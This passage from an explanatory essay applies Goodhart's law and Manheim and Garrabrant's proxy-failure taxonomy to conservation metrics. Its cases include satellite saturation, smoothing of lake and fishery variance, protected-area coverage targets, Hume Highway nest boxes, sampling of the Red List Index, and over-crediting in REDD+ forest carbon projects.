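Restoring land to maximize carbon can also neglect wildlife when no plantations are involved. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, trained a program to choose which degraded land to restore and tested it on 100 simulated landscapes, each with 500 invented species. Restoration meant removing the disturbance and letting plants recolonize. When the program was rewarded only for carbon and low costs, the net carbon gain was 24% and extinction risk fell for 30% of species. When biodiversity replaced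 carbon in the reward, the carbon gain was 11%. The four versions that gave biodiversity any weight lowered the risk for 71% to 76% of species, more than twice as many as the carbon-only version.

Planting a monoculture is an intervention, so a project that does it may also suffer a causal failure. But a buyer who only ranked existing stands by organic carbon could still pick the spruce stands over native forest, and would be wrong about plant diversity. This error is extremal because it applies a rule learned in naturally regrown forests to a planted one.

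### When the instrument levels off

Forest carbon is often an estimate, and the instrument used to make it can go out of range while the forest is still gaining carbon. Many radar and optical satellite signals change steadily as a young forest gains biomass (the mass of its plants), then level off once the forest is tall and dense. This is called saturation, and a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm fails in the same way.

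Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the satellite signal is 1 − e^(−b/100), where b is the biomass in tonnes per hectare. If a young forest falls from 100 tonnes to 50, the signal drops by 0.24. If loggers take 100 tonnes out of a forest that holds 400, they remove twice as much biomass, but the signal drops by only 0.03.

Analysts can run the curve backwards to estimate biomass from the signal, but where the curve flattens, a small error in the signal becomes a large error in biomass. In this example, the same signal error produces about 12 times as much biomass error at 300 tonnes as at 50. A programme that searches such a map for the highest values will look where the map is noisiest, so saturation also makes regressional failure worse.

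This affects Ferreira and colleagues' suggestion that their threshold of 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare could serve as a benchmark for separating disturbed from relatively undisturbed forest across the tropics. They count carbon as half of biomass, so the instrument would have to distinguish biomass levels well at around 200 tonnes per hectare. A sensor whose readings level off at lower biomass would put forests from both sides of the threshold in the same class.

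### Steady yields and sudden collapse

People who depend on a fishery, a pasture or a reservoir want it to be predictable, and managers can easily start to treat steady output as a sign of a healthy system. The goal is a system that keeps producing for decades, and the proxy is low variation from year to year.

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, argued that this proxy undermines the goal. Their "pathology" is that a system loses resilience, the ability to absorb shocks, when managers reduce its natural range of variation. In their account, command and control assumes that a problem is simple, with clear limits and roughly linear causes and effects. That assumption may be adequate close to the conditions managers are used to, but it fails badly when they push a complex system further. Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule"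 that managers should retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

Nearly two decades later, *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea in three mathematical models. Each system had a desirable state, a bad state and a threshold between them. The first was based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The modelled lake is clear when less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter it each year. Above 1.84 grams it becomes murky and full of algae. At intermediate inputs, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water.

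Carpenter and colleagues imagined a sewage plant operator who slightly adjusts the plant's discharge to counter recent shocks. As intended, the adjustment reduced fluctuations in water quality with periods of less than about six years. But it made slower fluctuations larger, and the lake left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it would have without the adjustment.

Engineers call this trade-off the waterbed effect. In a linear control system, the logarithm of the variance, added up over all frequencies, stays constant. If a manager halves the variance across one band of frequencies, it must double across another band of the same width, or rise by an equivalent amount elsewhere. No such exact law applies to lakes and fisheries, which are nonlinear, but the models behaved similarly. Near a threshold, slow fluctuations are more dangerous than fast ones because bad years come in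 a row, and their combined effect can carry the system across.

The other two models gave the same result. A simulated fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate when the manager smoothed the catch. Smoothing also raised the average catch slightly, which would have added to the pressure. On a simulated rangeland, woodland replaced grass at a lower cattle density when managers controlled woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady. When they instead damped the slow fluctuations and tolerated larger ones from year to year, grass stayed abundant at every cattle density tested.

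Smoothing may also hide the danger. Variance rises in many systems as they approach a threshold, so scientists can use it as a warning. A manager who suppresses the variance removes the warning, and the records may look reassuring until the system collapses.

This case is both a causal failure and a regime change. In an unmanaged lake, low variance can indicate that a threshold is far away. The failure is causal because the manager breaks this link by acting on the variance directly. The collapse is a regime change because a small increase in phosphorus has a completely different effect above the threshold than below it. Years of data from the clear lake would therefore be little help in predicting how the murky one behaves.

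Simplified models can also put the threshold in the wrong place, a failure called model insufficiency. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (2025) started with a model of harvesting and added a link between biodiversity and how well the ecosystem functions, which narrowed the range of harvesting the system could sustain. A manager who relied on the simpler model would expect some unsafe levels of harvesting to be safe.

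Outside the models, the evidence is mostly historical. Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a summary of a 1973 paper by Holling, recounts how sturgeon, herring and whitefish in the Great Lakes declined suddenly after long periods of heavy fishing and did not recover when fishing eased. Lake Michigan's trout had collapsed by the 1950s. The fishery was probably already taking the maximum sustainable yield, so the few additional fish killed by the sea lamprey, a parasite, may have triggered the collapse. Carpenter and colleagues describe irrigated farming in Australia's Goulburn–Broken catchment, where growers had adapted well to fluctuations in their high-value crops, but the standardized system made the groundwater salty and brought the region close to a critical threshold.

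These histories are consistent with the pathology, but they don't separate it from other causes. Heavy fishing can destroy a stock whether or not anyone smooths the catch, and irrigation can make groundwater salty even when nobody is trying to reduce variation. Carpenter and colleagues describe their evidence as a limited family of models combined with other literature. A direct test would compare similar lakes or pastures under the same average pressure, with managers smoothing the fluctuations in some and leaving them alone in others. The models give good reason to expect harm from smoothing, but nobody yet knows how often that harm occurs in the field or how large it is.

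### Poor at the top or poor everywhere

A weak relationship at high scores doesn't prove an extremal failure, because the proxy may have been weak all along. Analysts need data from the ordinary range too, and they need to compare slopes as well as correlations. If the goal rises by b for each unit of the metric M, with leftover variation e, the share of variation that the metric explains is

r² = b² var(M) / (b² var(M) + var(e))

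This share falls when M varies less, even if b is the same. A correlation of 0.7 drops to 0.44 when the spread of M is halved and nothing else changes. Liu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why local studies find weaker links than global ones. The correlation could therefore collapse in a study confined to high-scoring sites, even though each extra unit of the metric was still worth as much as before.

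This objection is weaker against Ferreira and colleagues' result than against most, because they fitted lines that could bend and found a positive slope below about 100 tonnes and none above it. Their carbon scale runs to about 300 tonnes, so a narrow range probably doesn't explain the flat part. Measurement error is also a weaker explanation, unless it was much worse in dense forest than in young forest. Remeasuring the richest sites more precisely would help settle that, because it would reduce a regressional error but not an extremal one.

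*Tree diversity and standing carbon stocks in smallholder forests of Ciamis Regency* (2026) found no correlation between carbon and species richness, or any other diversity index, in small Indonesian forests. Unless a wider range of forests in the district shows a link, a programme that paid for carbon in the hope of gaining tree species would be using a bad proxy even at modest levels, and a cap on carbon would not fix it. England's biodiversity units may be a similarly poor proxy for birds, if the apparent lack of a link between them is real.

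## Raising the metric without moving the goal: causal failures

Even a proxy that tracks its goal closely can fail once someone tries to raise the proxy. Woods with many tree cavities are usually old, and old woods shelter animals that young ones can't. If contractors screw a hundred nest boxes to trees in a young wood, it gains a hundred cavities but doesn't get any older. The link between cavities and wildlife held in woods as surveyors found them, but nobody had tested it in woods that someone had altered.

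The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a score from acting to produce it. E[G | M = m] is the average value of the goal among sites that have the score m. E[G | do(M = m)] is the average value if somebody acts to give sites that score. An agency that buys existing sites needs only the observed average, but one that plants, builds or designates needs the average under intervention. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, defines causal failure in much the same way. The correlation between the proxy and the goal is not causal, so intervening on the proxy may fail to intervene on the goal.

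### Where the regulator acts

Manheim and Garrabrant draw one causal diagram for each place where a regulator might step in. In a shared-cause intervention, the regulator acts on something that drives both the metric and the goal:

goal ← X → metric

Suppose clean water increases both mayflies, which an agency counts, and fish, which it wants. Each equals water quality (X) plus its own independent error. X has a variance of 9 across rivers and each error has a variance of 1, so the correlation between mayflies and fish is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The agency then cleans every river to the same high standard. X no longer varies, so the remaining differences in mayflies are unrelated to fish and the correlation drops to zero. This failure is fairly mild because the fish did benefit. The agency goes wrong only if it keeps using mayflies to decide where to spend money next.

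An intermediary intervention does less good. Here the goal produces something that in turn produces the metric:

goal → X → metric

If the goal is old woodland, the metric might be a surveyor's count of the hollows that form in old trees. Adding artificial hollows raises the count without making the woodland any older.

In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly, so its earlier relationship to the goal no longer matters. An agency that reports on a fixed sample of species could do this by looking after those species and neglecting everything else.

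A regulator who overlooks a cause shared by the metric and the goal, but only selects sites, has a regressional or extremal problem rather than a causal one. A carbon buyer choosing among undisturbed Amazon forests is an example. Protected areas are harder to classify because a government that designates land is both selecting a site and intervening in it.

### Protected land that nobody was clearing

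In 2010 the world's governments adopted Aichi Target 11, which called for protected areas or similar measures on at least 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020. It also required these areas to be well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems, but these qualities are much harder to measure than the percentage covered. Between 2010 and 2019, protected areas grew from 14.1% to 15.3% of land and from 2.9% to 7.5% of the sea.

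Forest inside protected areas tends to survive better than forest outside, but part of the difference comes from location, because protected areas are often on land that few people would have cleared anyway. This makes coverage look like a better proxy for survival than it is. Joppa and Pfaff's *High and Far* (2009) examined protected areas in 147 countries and found that most national networks are biased towards higher ground, steeper slopes and places far from roads and cities.

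Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's unprotected forest loses 20% of its area in a decade and the government is considering two parks of 100,000 hectares each.

| Proposed park | Loss without protection | Loss with protection | Forest saved | Apparent saving, compared with the 20% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no clearing inside | 1% | 0% | 1,000 ha | 20,000 ha |
| On the farming frontier, with weak enforcement | 30% | 15% | 15,000 ha | 5,000 ha |

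Both parks add the same amount to coverage. A comparison with average unprotected land makes the remote park look four times as effective as the frontier park, although it saves only a fifteenth as much forest. The remote park's over-crediting ratio would be 20.

Evaluators can reduce this error by matching each protected area with unprotected land that has a similar slope, soil and distance from roads. Joppa and Pfaff did this country by country in *Global protected area impacts* (2011). They found that protection reduced the clearing of natural land in 75% of countries, but accounting for the land's characteristics cut the estimated effect by half or more in about 80% of countries.

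Remoteness is a shared cause because it makes land easier to designate and also keeps the forest standing. But designating another valley doesn't make it more remote. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the government's action is closest to metric manipulation, and the shared cause explains why the metric looked so good beforehand. MIRI's broader definition fits the case better. A regressional failure fits poorly, because random error would not push most countries' parks towards the same kind of land.

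Barnes, Glew and colleagues explicitly applied Goodhart's law to Target 11 in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* (2018). They compared counting hectares to judging a health service by its number of beds, without asking whether it has trained staff or whether its patients live. By then, at least 40% of countries had designated 17% of their land as protected. Yet protected areas' coverage of different ecosystems had improved only slightly over the previous decade, no more than if governments had placed the new areas at random. Only 30% of marine protected areas had the capacity for effective management.

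Barnes and colleagues attribute much of this to cost. Protecting land is cheap where few people want to use it, so a government that needs hectares will look for them there. This strategic response adds adversarial pressure to the causal failure.

Extra coverage can even set the goal back. If a country doubles its protected land on the same budget, each hectare gets half the money, and effective parks may stop working. Barnes and colleagues call this resource dilution. They also warn that meeting a percentage target removes the pressure to protect more, whatever the state of the wildlife.

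Protection can still slow wildlife declines. Nowakowski and colleagues, in *Protected areas slow declines unevenly across the tetrapod tree of life* (2023), analysed 2,239 populations of land vertebrates. On average, those in protected areas declined by 0.4% a year, compared with 1.8% at similar sites without protection. IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, cites a model in which conservation spending between 1996 and 2008 reduced biodiversity loss in 109 countries by an average of 29%, and an estimate that the status of ungulates (hoofed mammals) would have declined nearly eight times as much without conservation efforts. Those two figures cover conservation of every kind, so they are little help in judging what one more hectare of park achieves.

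That last hectare will soon matter more, because in 2022 governments replaced the Aichi targets with a new set that calls for conserving 30% of land and 30% of the sea by 2030. The *Protected Planet Report 2024* put coverage at 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea, which left more than 12 percentage points to add on land and more than 21 at sea in about six years. Governments rushing to meet the target will find remote places the quickest to designate, and designation probably changes least there.

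Coverage is still worth recording. *The why, what, and how of global biodiversity indicators* distinguishes between indicators used to raise awareness, to audit management and to inform policy. A coverage figure works well for auditing whether a government has designated the land it promised. To decide where to put the next park, officials need an estimate of avoided loss, which is how Pressey and colleagues propose measuring impact.

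### Nest boxes for hollow trees

When road builders widened the Hume Highway, which links Sydney and Melbourne, they cleared trees with an estimated 587 hollows. Eucalypts take many decades to form hollows, and many Australian animals nest or sleep in them. The authorities required one nest box for every lost hollow, and contractors put up 587, so the offset was complete as measured by the number of cavities. The boxes were mainly for three threatened species: the squirrel glider (a small marsupial), the superb parrot and the brown treecreeper.

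In *The anatomy of a failed offset*, Lindenmayer, Crane and colleagues (2017) checked what was living in the boxes. They could not safely monitor 263 of them, many of which were too close to the road. They surveyed the other 324 six times between 2010 and 2013, making 2,485 checks in all.

| Species | Records in boxes over four years | Highest share of accessible boxes used in one survey | Share of hollow-bearing trees used, from other studies in the region |
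|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel glider | 7 | 2.1% | about 10% |
| Superb parrot | 0 | 0% | 4.7% |
| Brown treecreeper | 2 | 0.76% | no data |

Parrots could get into 185 of the boxes, and would have nested in about nine of those each spring if they had worked as well as hollow-bearing trees do elsewhere in the region. Boxes designed for particular species did no better than the rest. Only one of the seven glider records came from a glider box, and neither of the treecreeper records came from a treecreeper box.

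The comparison is imperfect because Lindenmayer and colleagues could not get the data ecologists had collected on the highway trees before the clearing, so they had to estimate the counterfactual from trees elsewhere. Parrots were also scarce nearby, appearing at 2% of long-term sites in 2011 and 13% in 2013. Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the treecreeper, which appeared at 22% and 33% of those sites.

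The share of boxes in use would have been even more misleading, although it is a slightly better metric. In every survey, 45% to 65% of the boxes contained an animal or signs of one. Most of the occupants were common possums, a mouse-sized marsupial called the yellow-footed antechinus, and introduced species such as black rats and honeybees. A programme that reported only occupancy could have claimed success while housing possible competitors of the species it was supposed to help.

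The boxes also have to last until the remaining trees grow replacement hollows, which Lindenmayer and colleagues estimate will take 50 to 100 years. Within four years, 27 of the 324 boxes had become useless, mostly because they fell down or were apparently stolen. If losses continued at that rate and nobody replaced the boxes, about a third would be left after 50 years. Goldingay, Thomas and Shanty (2018), however, found that community groups can sustain nest-box projects for several decades with only infrequent maintenance.

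How well the case fits the intermediary diagram depends on the goal. If the goal is old woodland with everything that lives in it, the case fits well, because old trees produce hollows, surveyors count hollows, and the programme supplied the hollows without the trees. If the goal is only the three species, the arrow between hollows and animals runs the other way, because hollows help these animals breed. A box as good as a hollow would then have served the goal, and the mistake was to count a box as equal to a hollow before anyone had shown that it worked as well for the animals.

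On that second reading, nest boxes could still work. Other researchers have found squirrel gliders living in boxes designed for them, possibly because natural hollows were scarcer there or gliders were more numerous. Along the Hume Highway, contractors had often attached the boxes badly to thin trees. The researchers there called the scheme "completely ineffective" in The Conversation's *The plan to protect wildlife displaced by the Hume Highway has failed*, but that verdict needn't apply to every nest box.

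Lindenmayer and colleagues calculate that gliders would need at least five trees with suitable nest boxes for every hollow-bearing tree lost. Raising the ratio is a common remedy for weak offsets and makes sense when each unit does some good, but it can't help the superb parrot, which used none of the boxes.

### What tests of England's metric can show

England's biodiversity units similarly use habitat type and condition as a proxy for the species that usually come with them. Marshall and colleagues found a weak link between the units and plants, and no significant link with birds or butterflies. An earlier, preliminary study by Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested a previous version of the metric in southern England and found no consistent relationship between a site's score and the number of conservation-priority species recorded there.

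Marshall and colleagues' results for plants are a little better than the 1% increase in species suggests, because sites with more units also tended to have rarer plants. For each extra unit per hectare, the average plant at a site grew in about 16 fewer of the 10-kilometre squares that cover Great Britain, and had declined slightly more steeply in the past. Higher unit scores are therefore associated, though weakly, with the plants that conservationists care about.

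The lack of a significant relationship for birds may be partly due to how it was tested. Each plant plot had its own unit score. For birds, Marshall and colleagues had to average the scores of all plots within 500 metres of the route observers walked, and some routes ran beside land they could not enter. Error in a predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero, so a modest real relationship could have gone undetected. For butterflies, they used a smaller distance of 100 metres and also found no significant relationship.

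The metric probably also misses some of a site's ecological value. Marshall told the University of Cambridge that cropland varies greatly in ecological value depending on how farmers manage it, yet all of it gets a low score. A farmer could therefore do a lot for wildlife without earning much credit. More worryingly, Marshall and colleagues say that some invertebrates depend on features that habitat metrics overlook, undervalue or even treat as defects. A landowner who removed such a feature to improve a site's condition score would gain units while harming the invertebrates that depend on it.

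All these tests used existing habitat, so they estimate E[G | M = m], not the value of a newly produced unit. An old meadow has had decades to collect its plants and insects, and its neighbours may be old meadows too. A field sown last year can reach the same score without any of that. Ecologists could measure the difference at England's new offset sites by surveying them before and after the work, alongside similar unchanged land.

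### Looking after the sample

Barnes and colleagues want governments to drop area targets and commit to outcomes. Their model is Aichi Target 12, on preventing extinctions, which governments track partly with the Red List Index. Newton's *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (2011) had already raised the possibility that such an index would fail in the same way once it became a target.

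IUCN's Red List places species in categories according to their risk of extinction. The index gives each species a number: 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. Then

index = 1 − (sum of the numbers) / (5 × number of species)

so a value of 1 means that every species is of Least Concern, and 0 means that all of them are gone. Only genuine changes in a species' status count, which should stop anyone from improving the index by correcting old records.

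Botanists know of almost 380,000 plant species, far too many to assess. In *Green Plants in the Red*, Brummitt, Bachman and colleagues (2015) therefore drew random samples of 1,500 species from each large group they covered, and calculated an overall index of 0.86. They also raised Newton's problem about their own index. Conservationists could concentrate on the sampled plants, raising the index without helping the rest.

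Brummitt and colleagues' figures show how much the index could rise if conservationists helped only the sampled species. Monocots, which include grasses, orchids and palms, number about 71,000 species. They had enough information to categorize 902 of the sampled monocots, and 158 of these were threatened. The formula gives the group an index of 0.89, which would rise to about 0.98 if conservationists brought all 158 back to Least Concern. But the same proportions imply that around 12,500 monocot species are threatened worldwide, so conservationists could achieve an almost perfect score by helping only about one in 80 of them.

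Brummitt and colleagues accept that the risk exists but give reasons to think it is small. The sample contains thousands of species from many groups and regions, and the wider index will eventually cover tens of thousands, so they find it hard to see how the whole index could rise without a real improvement. They also point out that 59% of the threatened plants qualified because of a small range, which is usually fragmented and still shrinking or deteriorating. Improving the status of such a plant will often require protecting its habitat, which also benefits neighbouring species.

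The habitat argument is stronger, because protecting habitat to raise the metric also advances the goal. This applies less to plants that a botanic garden can propagate and replant. The size of the sample is less reassuring. Targeting a few hundred plants would be expensive, but far cheaper than targeting the thousands of threatened species outside the sample. The problem hardly arises for birds, mammals and amphibians, because IUCN assesses nearly every species, leaving no small sample to favour.

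For now, this failure is only predicted. Brummitt and colleagues give no example of anyone choosing to conserve a plant because it was in the sample, and few organizations have both the money to do this and a stake in a global average. Drawing a fresh random sample at each reassessment would reveal the problem, because the original plants would be doing better than the new ones.

### More species in every wood

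Species richness, the number of species in a place, is the most common measure of biodiversity, but it doesn't reflect which species are present. *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 237 comparisons of how biodiversity responds to environmental change. Of these, 80% used richness and 18% used only richness.

Imagine two woods with ten bird species each. Six species live in both, and each wood also has four specialists found nowhere else, for a total of 14 species. A manager opens up both woods with paths and clearings. The eight specialists, which were the species most in need of protection, disappear, and the same six new generalist species move into each wood. Each wood now has 12 species, a gain of 20%, but the total across both has fallen from 14 to 12.

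The timing of a species count can also make a project look better than it is. A single newcomer adds a species to the list, but a species comes off only when every individual is gone. Fletcher and colleagues explain that richness can therefore stay level or rise while most species are becoming less abundant. A project that disturbs a habitat and counts its species soon afterwards will record new species before the losses show up.

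Fletcher and colleagues show that richness misleads people who use it to judge a project, but not that managers deliberately raise it. Their clearest case is an abandoned farm in north-east England, where the aim was to let woodland return. Over 33 years, woodland birds increased in both species and numbers, so the project was succeeding, but total bird richness fell because farmland species left as the scrub grew. A manager whose funding depended on richness would have had good reason to cut the scrub back.

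## When landowners, developers and governments respond to the metric: adversarial failures

Adversarial failures involve people with aims other than the funder's goal of more wildlife, such as selling as many credits as possible or clearing land before a ban takes effect. A manager who cut back scrub to keep a grant would still share the funder's goal.

Campbell's law and the cobra effect both describe adversarial failures. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and distort whatever it was meant to track. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Campbell's law" more narrowly, for cases where agents already have their own goals, know how the regulator will use the metric, and choose among their options accordingly. In the cobra effect, the regulator changes what the agents want, usually by paying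 them, and they change the world to collect the payment.

Suppose a scheme pays for forest that would otherwise have disappeared. Enrolling a steep, remote wood that nobody would have cleared is an example of Campbell's law. If the scheme compares each year's clearing with the past, felling extra trees this year to make next year look better is an example of the cobra effect. The two can be hard to tell apart because the motive in both cases is money, but it helps to ask whether anyone did something to the land that they would not otherwise have done. Enrolling the steep wood makes the accounts wrong without changing the forest, although whoever buys the credits may then emit more. Felling extra trees damages the forest itself.

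Both owners may have obeyed every rule. Fraud involves a false statement of fact, such as a doctored map or a claim to someone else's land, which auditors can check. Strategic choice is harder to police because a developer who picks the most generous of several approved methods will pass the audit. Most research on forest carbon concerns choices that the rules allowed.

### How a forest project gets its baseline

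REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation) is a framework for paying people to keep tropical forest standing. Avoided-deforestation projects make up nearly a quarter of the voluntary carbon market, according to *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones et al., 2025).

Developers of the first REDD+ projects could choose among several methods approved by Verra, an organization that certifies carbon credits. Each method required the developer to pick a reference area outside the project and measure how much forest it had lost in the past. The developer then used that history to forecast how much forest the project area would lose without protection, using a historical average, a trend line or a simulation, depending on the method. Some methods required the reference area to face similar pressures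 to the project, within 10% or 20% of the range found there, but one had no defined requirement.

The forecast is the baseline, so the seller of the credits can influence both things that determine the baseline, and gains if it is too high.

### What 44 projects claimed and achieved

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 REDD+ projects, 45% of those producing credits by 2020. The evaluators had compared each project with similar unprotected land, measuring after the fact how much forest was lost on both.

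Of the 44 projects, 36 lost less forest than the comparison land and eight lost more. Swinfield and colleagues could calculate a confidence interval for 42 projects. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of the projects that lost less forest and for only one that lost more.

Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The mean of the individual projects' over-crediting ratios was 4.1 (2.7 to 7.0). The aggregate is higher mainly because it gives more weight to the projects that claimed the most, and without the nine biggest issuers it falls to about 4.0. The aggregate also counts the eight projects that lost more forest than expected, which the mean leaves out because a ratio makes no sense when the benefit is negative. The aggregate is therefore closer to what someone buying credits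 at random would have faced, since the mean covers only projects that did some good.

Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, achieved more than they claimed. Julia Jones, who co-wrote the synthesis, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". That is fair to the people protecting the forests, but if a buyer has used ten credits to justify ten tonnes of emissions and only one credit was real, nine of those tonnes have not been offset.

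A 2025 evaluation of 52 REDD+ initiatives by Tang and colleagues sounds more pessimistic. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, it found that only a minority achieved meaningful reductions in deforestation and that 19% met their reported emissions targets. This appears to conflict with the 36 successes out of 44, mostly because the standards of proof differ. When Swinfield and colleagues count only statistically significant successes, they too find them in only 29% of the projects they could test. The two results are not independent, because Tang and colleagues' evaluation is one of the six in the synthesis.

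### Taking the gap apart

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to investigate where the excess came from. They started with the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and replaced its components one at a time with the developers' own until they reached the figure Verra had certified.

| Calculation | Median avoided deforestation (% of forest a year) | Change | Share of the gap |
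|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18 | | |
| Use the developer's figure for clearing inside the project | 0.20 | +0.02 | 2% |
| Use the developer's reference area as the comparison | 0.64 | +0.44 | 57% |
| Correct for clearing that the developers' maps tend to miss | 0.35 | −0.29 | −37% |
| Use the developer's forecast, which gives the certified figure | 0.95 | +0.60 | 78% |

The positive shares add up to 137%, and subtracting the 37% brings the total to 100%. The 37% is negative because the developers' own forest maps recorded less clearing than the European Union map that Swinfield and colleagues used. Across the 17 projects, the typical developer's map showed 0.58 times as much clearing inside the project as the European Union map did. Project documents did not report how much clearing the developers had found in their reference areas, so Swinfield and colleagues assumed that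 the same proportion applied there. On that assumption, the developers' maps would have shown less clearing in the reference areas too. The reference areas therefore account for less of the certified claim than the 57% suggests, and the forecasts account for more.

The share of the gap that forecasting explains depends on that one assumption. Forecasting accounts for about 40% of the gap without the correction (the step from 0.64 to 0.95) and about 78% with it. The correction also lowers the combined share of the reference areas and the maps used on them from 57% to 20%.

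The sample is also small, and most of the individual steps were not statistically significant. For example, clearing in the reference areas was about 1.7 times as fast as on the independent comparison land, but with 17 projects a difference of that size could be chance. The decomposition is reasonable evidence that reference areas and forecasts both inflated the claims, but it is too rough to show which inflated them more.

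### How much of the gap needs a strategist

A developer trying to sell as many credits as possible would choose a reference area under heavier deforestation pressure than the project. The 17 reference areas fit that description, since they were significantly easier to reach than the projects and had significantly less forest at the start. One Peruvian project bordered its reference area, yet the average travel time to the nearest healthcare, used as a proxy for access to markets, was 25.5 hours from the project and 13.8 hours from the reference area. Forest covered 95% of the project and 78% of the reference area.

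But a careless developer could easily have made the same choice. Conservation projects tend to end up on remote land, as Joppa and Pfaff found for protected areas, and land next to a very remote forest is usually a little less remote. The reference-area step in the decomposition also mixes differences in place with differences in time, because Swinfield and colleagues measured clearing in the reference areas during the historical period that developers had used, but on the comparison land during the project itself. If deforestation slowed between the two periods, some of the 57% is due to the slowdown.

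Such a slowdown happened in Brazil. *Overstated Carbon Emission Reductions from Voluntary Redd+ Projects in the Brazilian Amazon* found that baselines were consistently higher than actual deforestation on comparison land, and attributed part of the gap to a regional fall in deforestation during the projects' early years. Developers can overstate baselines this way without cheating. Carrying a past trend into a period with different policies and prices is an extremal error.

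The forecasts were also poor in general. West and colleagues cite an examination of nine projects in which the models' accuracy at reproducing past deforestation, on a scale from 0% to 100%, never exceeded 11.7% and was below 1% in three. Poor forecasting alone should produce errors in both directions, but these errors mostly inflated the projects' claims. Certified claims were significantly too high in 32 of the 42 projects that Swinfield and colleagues could test, and only three of the 44 had delivered more than they claimed. The errors could have shared a direction because of a surprise that affected many projects at once, such as Brazil's slowdown, or because people chose among forecasts.

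Letting developers choose among methods can turn errors that would average out into a large bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project truly avoids 0.2% of deforestation a year, and that four approved methods each estimate this correctly on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A developer who picks a method at random will be right on average, but one who runs all four and submits the highest estimate will claim about 0.51% on average, an over-crediting ratio of 2.5. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the developer profits from the error. The same bias arises across projects if developers drop those with low forecasts.

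Swinfield and colleagues found some direct evidence of this. Earlier research had shown that projects tend to select whichever approved method gives a higher estimate. They found that for most projects, other approved methods, or the same method with different settings, could have produced more credible estimates. In four projects, one of Verra's methods gave results that did not differ significantly from the independent estimates. The certification bodies were a weak check because they too had a financial interest in more credits.

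None of this shows what a particular developer intended. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026), a post about the synthesis, says the choices all leaned towards over-crediting, but "sometimes inadvertently". A developer may use a method because a consultant knows it, or keep looking for mistakes in a model until the answer seems high enough and then stop. The incentive can bias the result in either case, so a programme doesn't need to prove bad faith before taking the choice away from the seller.

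West and colleagues point out that developers also know more than certifiers do about how threatened a forest is, and can therefore set up projects where the threat is low. This is a form of adverse selection, because the forests that need the least protection are the cheapest to enrol. Insurers face the same problem when the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy.

West and colleagues describe a more careful approach in the Suruí project in the Brazilian Amazon, whose developers combined Indigenous people's knowledge of the area with a properly validated model. Its baseline was the only one of 12 in the region whose trend matched an independent estimate. A sound baseline makes credits accurate, but it couldn't keep out the illegal miners and ranchers who moved into the territory and caused the project to fail.

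### The industry's objections

Some people in the carbon industry reject the finding of over-crediting altogether. They argue that independent methods give conflicting results, that the global forest maps omit clearing that shows up on local maps, and that academics overlook local conditions.

The methods disagree about individual projects. Swinfield and colleagues allowed for this by building their confidence intervals from the spread of the independent estimates, and 32 of the certified claims still lay above those intervals. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because three of the six evaluations used the same forest map and several of the evaluators are co-authors of the synthesis. But only a very large shared error could account for a tenfold gap.

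The objection about maps is easier to test. If the global maps missed clearing, they would show less of it than the developers' maps do. Swinfield and colleagues found the opposite in 36 project areas, where the median clearing rate was 0.26% a year on the European Union map and 0.17% on the developers' maps. When they changed the definition of forest and counted only long-lasting clearing, the difference disappeared but did not reverse. They could not compare the maps in the reference areas, where the industry's argument matters most, because the developers had not published those figures.

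The objection about local conditions is the strongest, because no set of maps records everything that leads a farmer to clear one valley and leave another. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues asked how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the gap, using as a benchmark how easily people can reach a forest, one of the strongest known influences on deforestation. The University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* reports that for many of the projects the factor would have to be implausibly strong. Swinfield and colleagues report that it would need several times the effect of the most influential factor already in the analysis. They concede that their measure of access is imperfect, because it uses travel times to healthcare, which isn't always near a sawmill or cattle market, and the data are from 2019, after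 most of the projects had begun.

At least part of the industry accepts ex post analysis. Pauly, Crosse and colleagues (2024) also use it in *A holistic approach to assessing REDD+ forest loss baselines*, and several of them work for companies that develop or market REDD+ projects.

The true gap could be even larger, because the synthesis covers avoided deforestation inside the projects and does not subtract leakage. Developers gain from underestimating leakage just as they gain from a high baseline. West and colleagues cite a review of 75 projects, which deducted an average of 2.6% for clearing that moved elsewhere and 4.4% for effects on timber and farm markets. Another review found an average leakage estimate of 39.6% for the forest sector, although individual estimates ranged from −10% to 100%. In Zambia, Santos found that a programme reduced deforestation inside protected areas but increased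 tree loss outside them by more than it had saved, so measurements taken only inside the boundaries would have shown a success.

### Choosing a market

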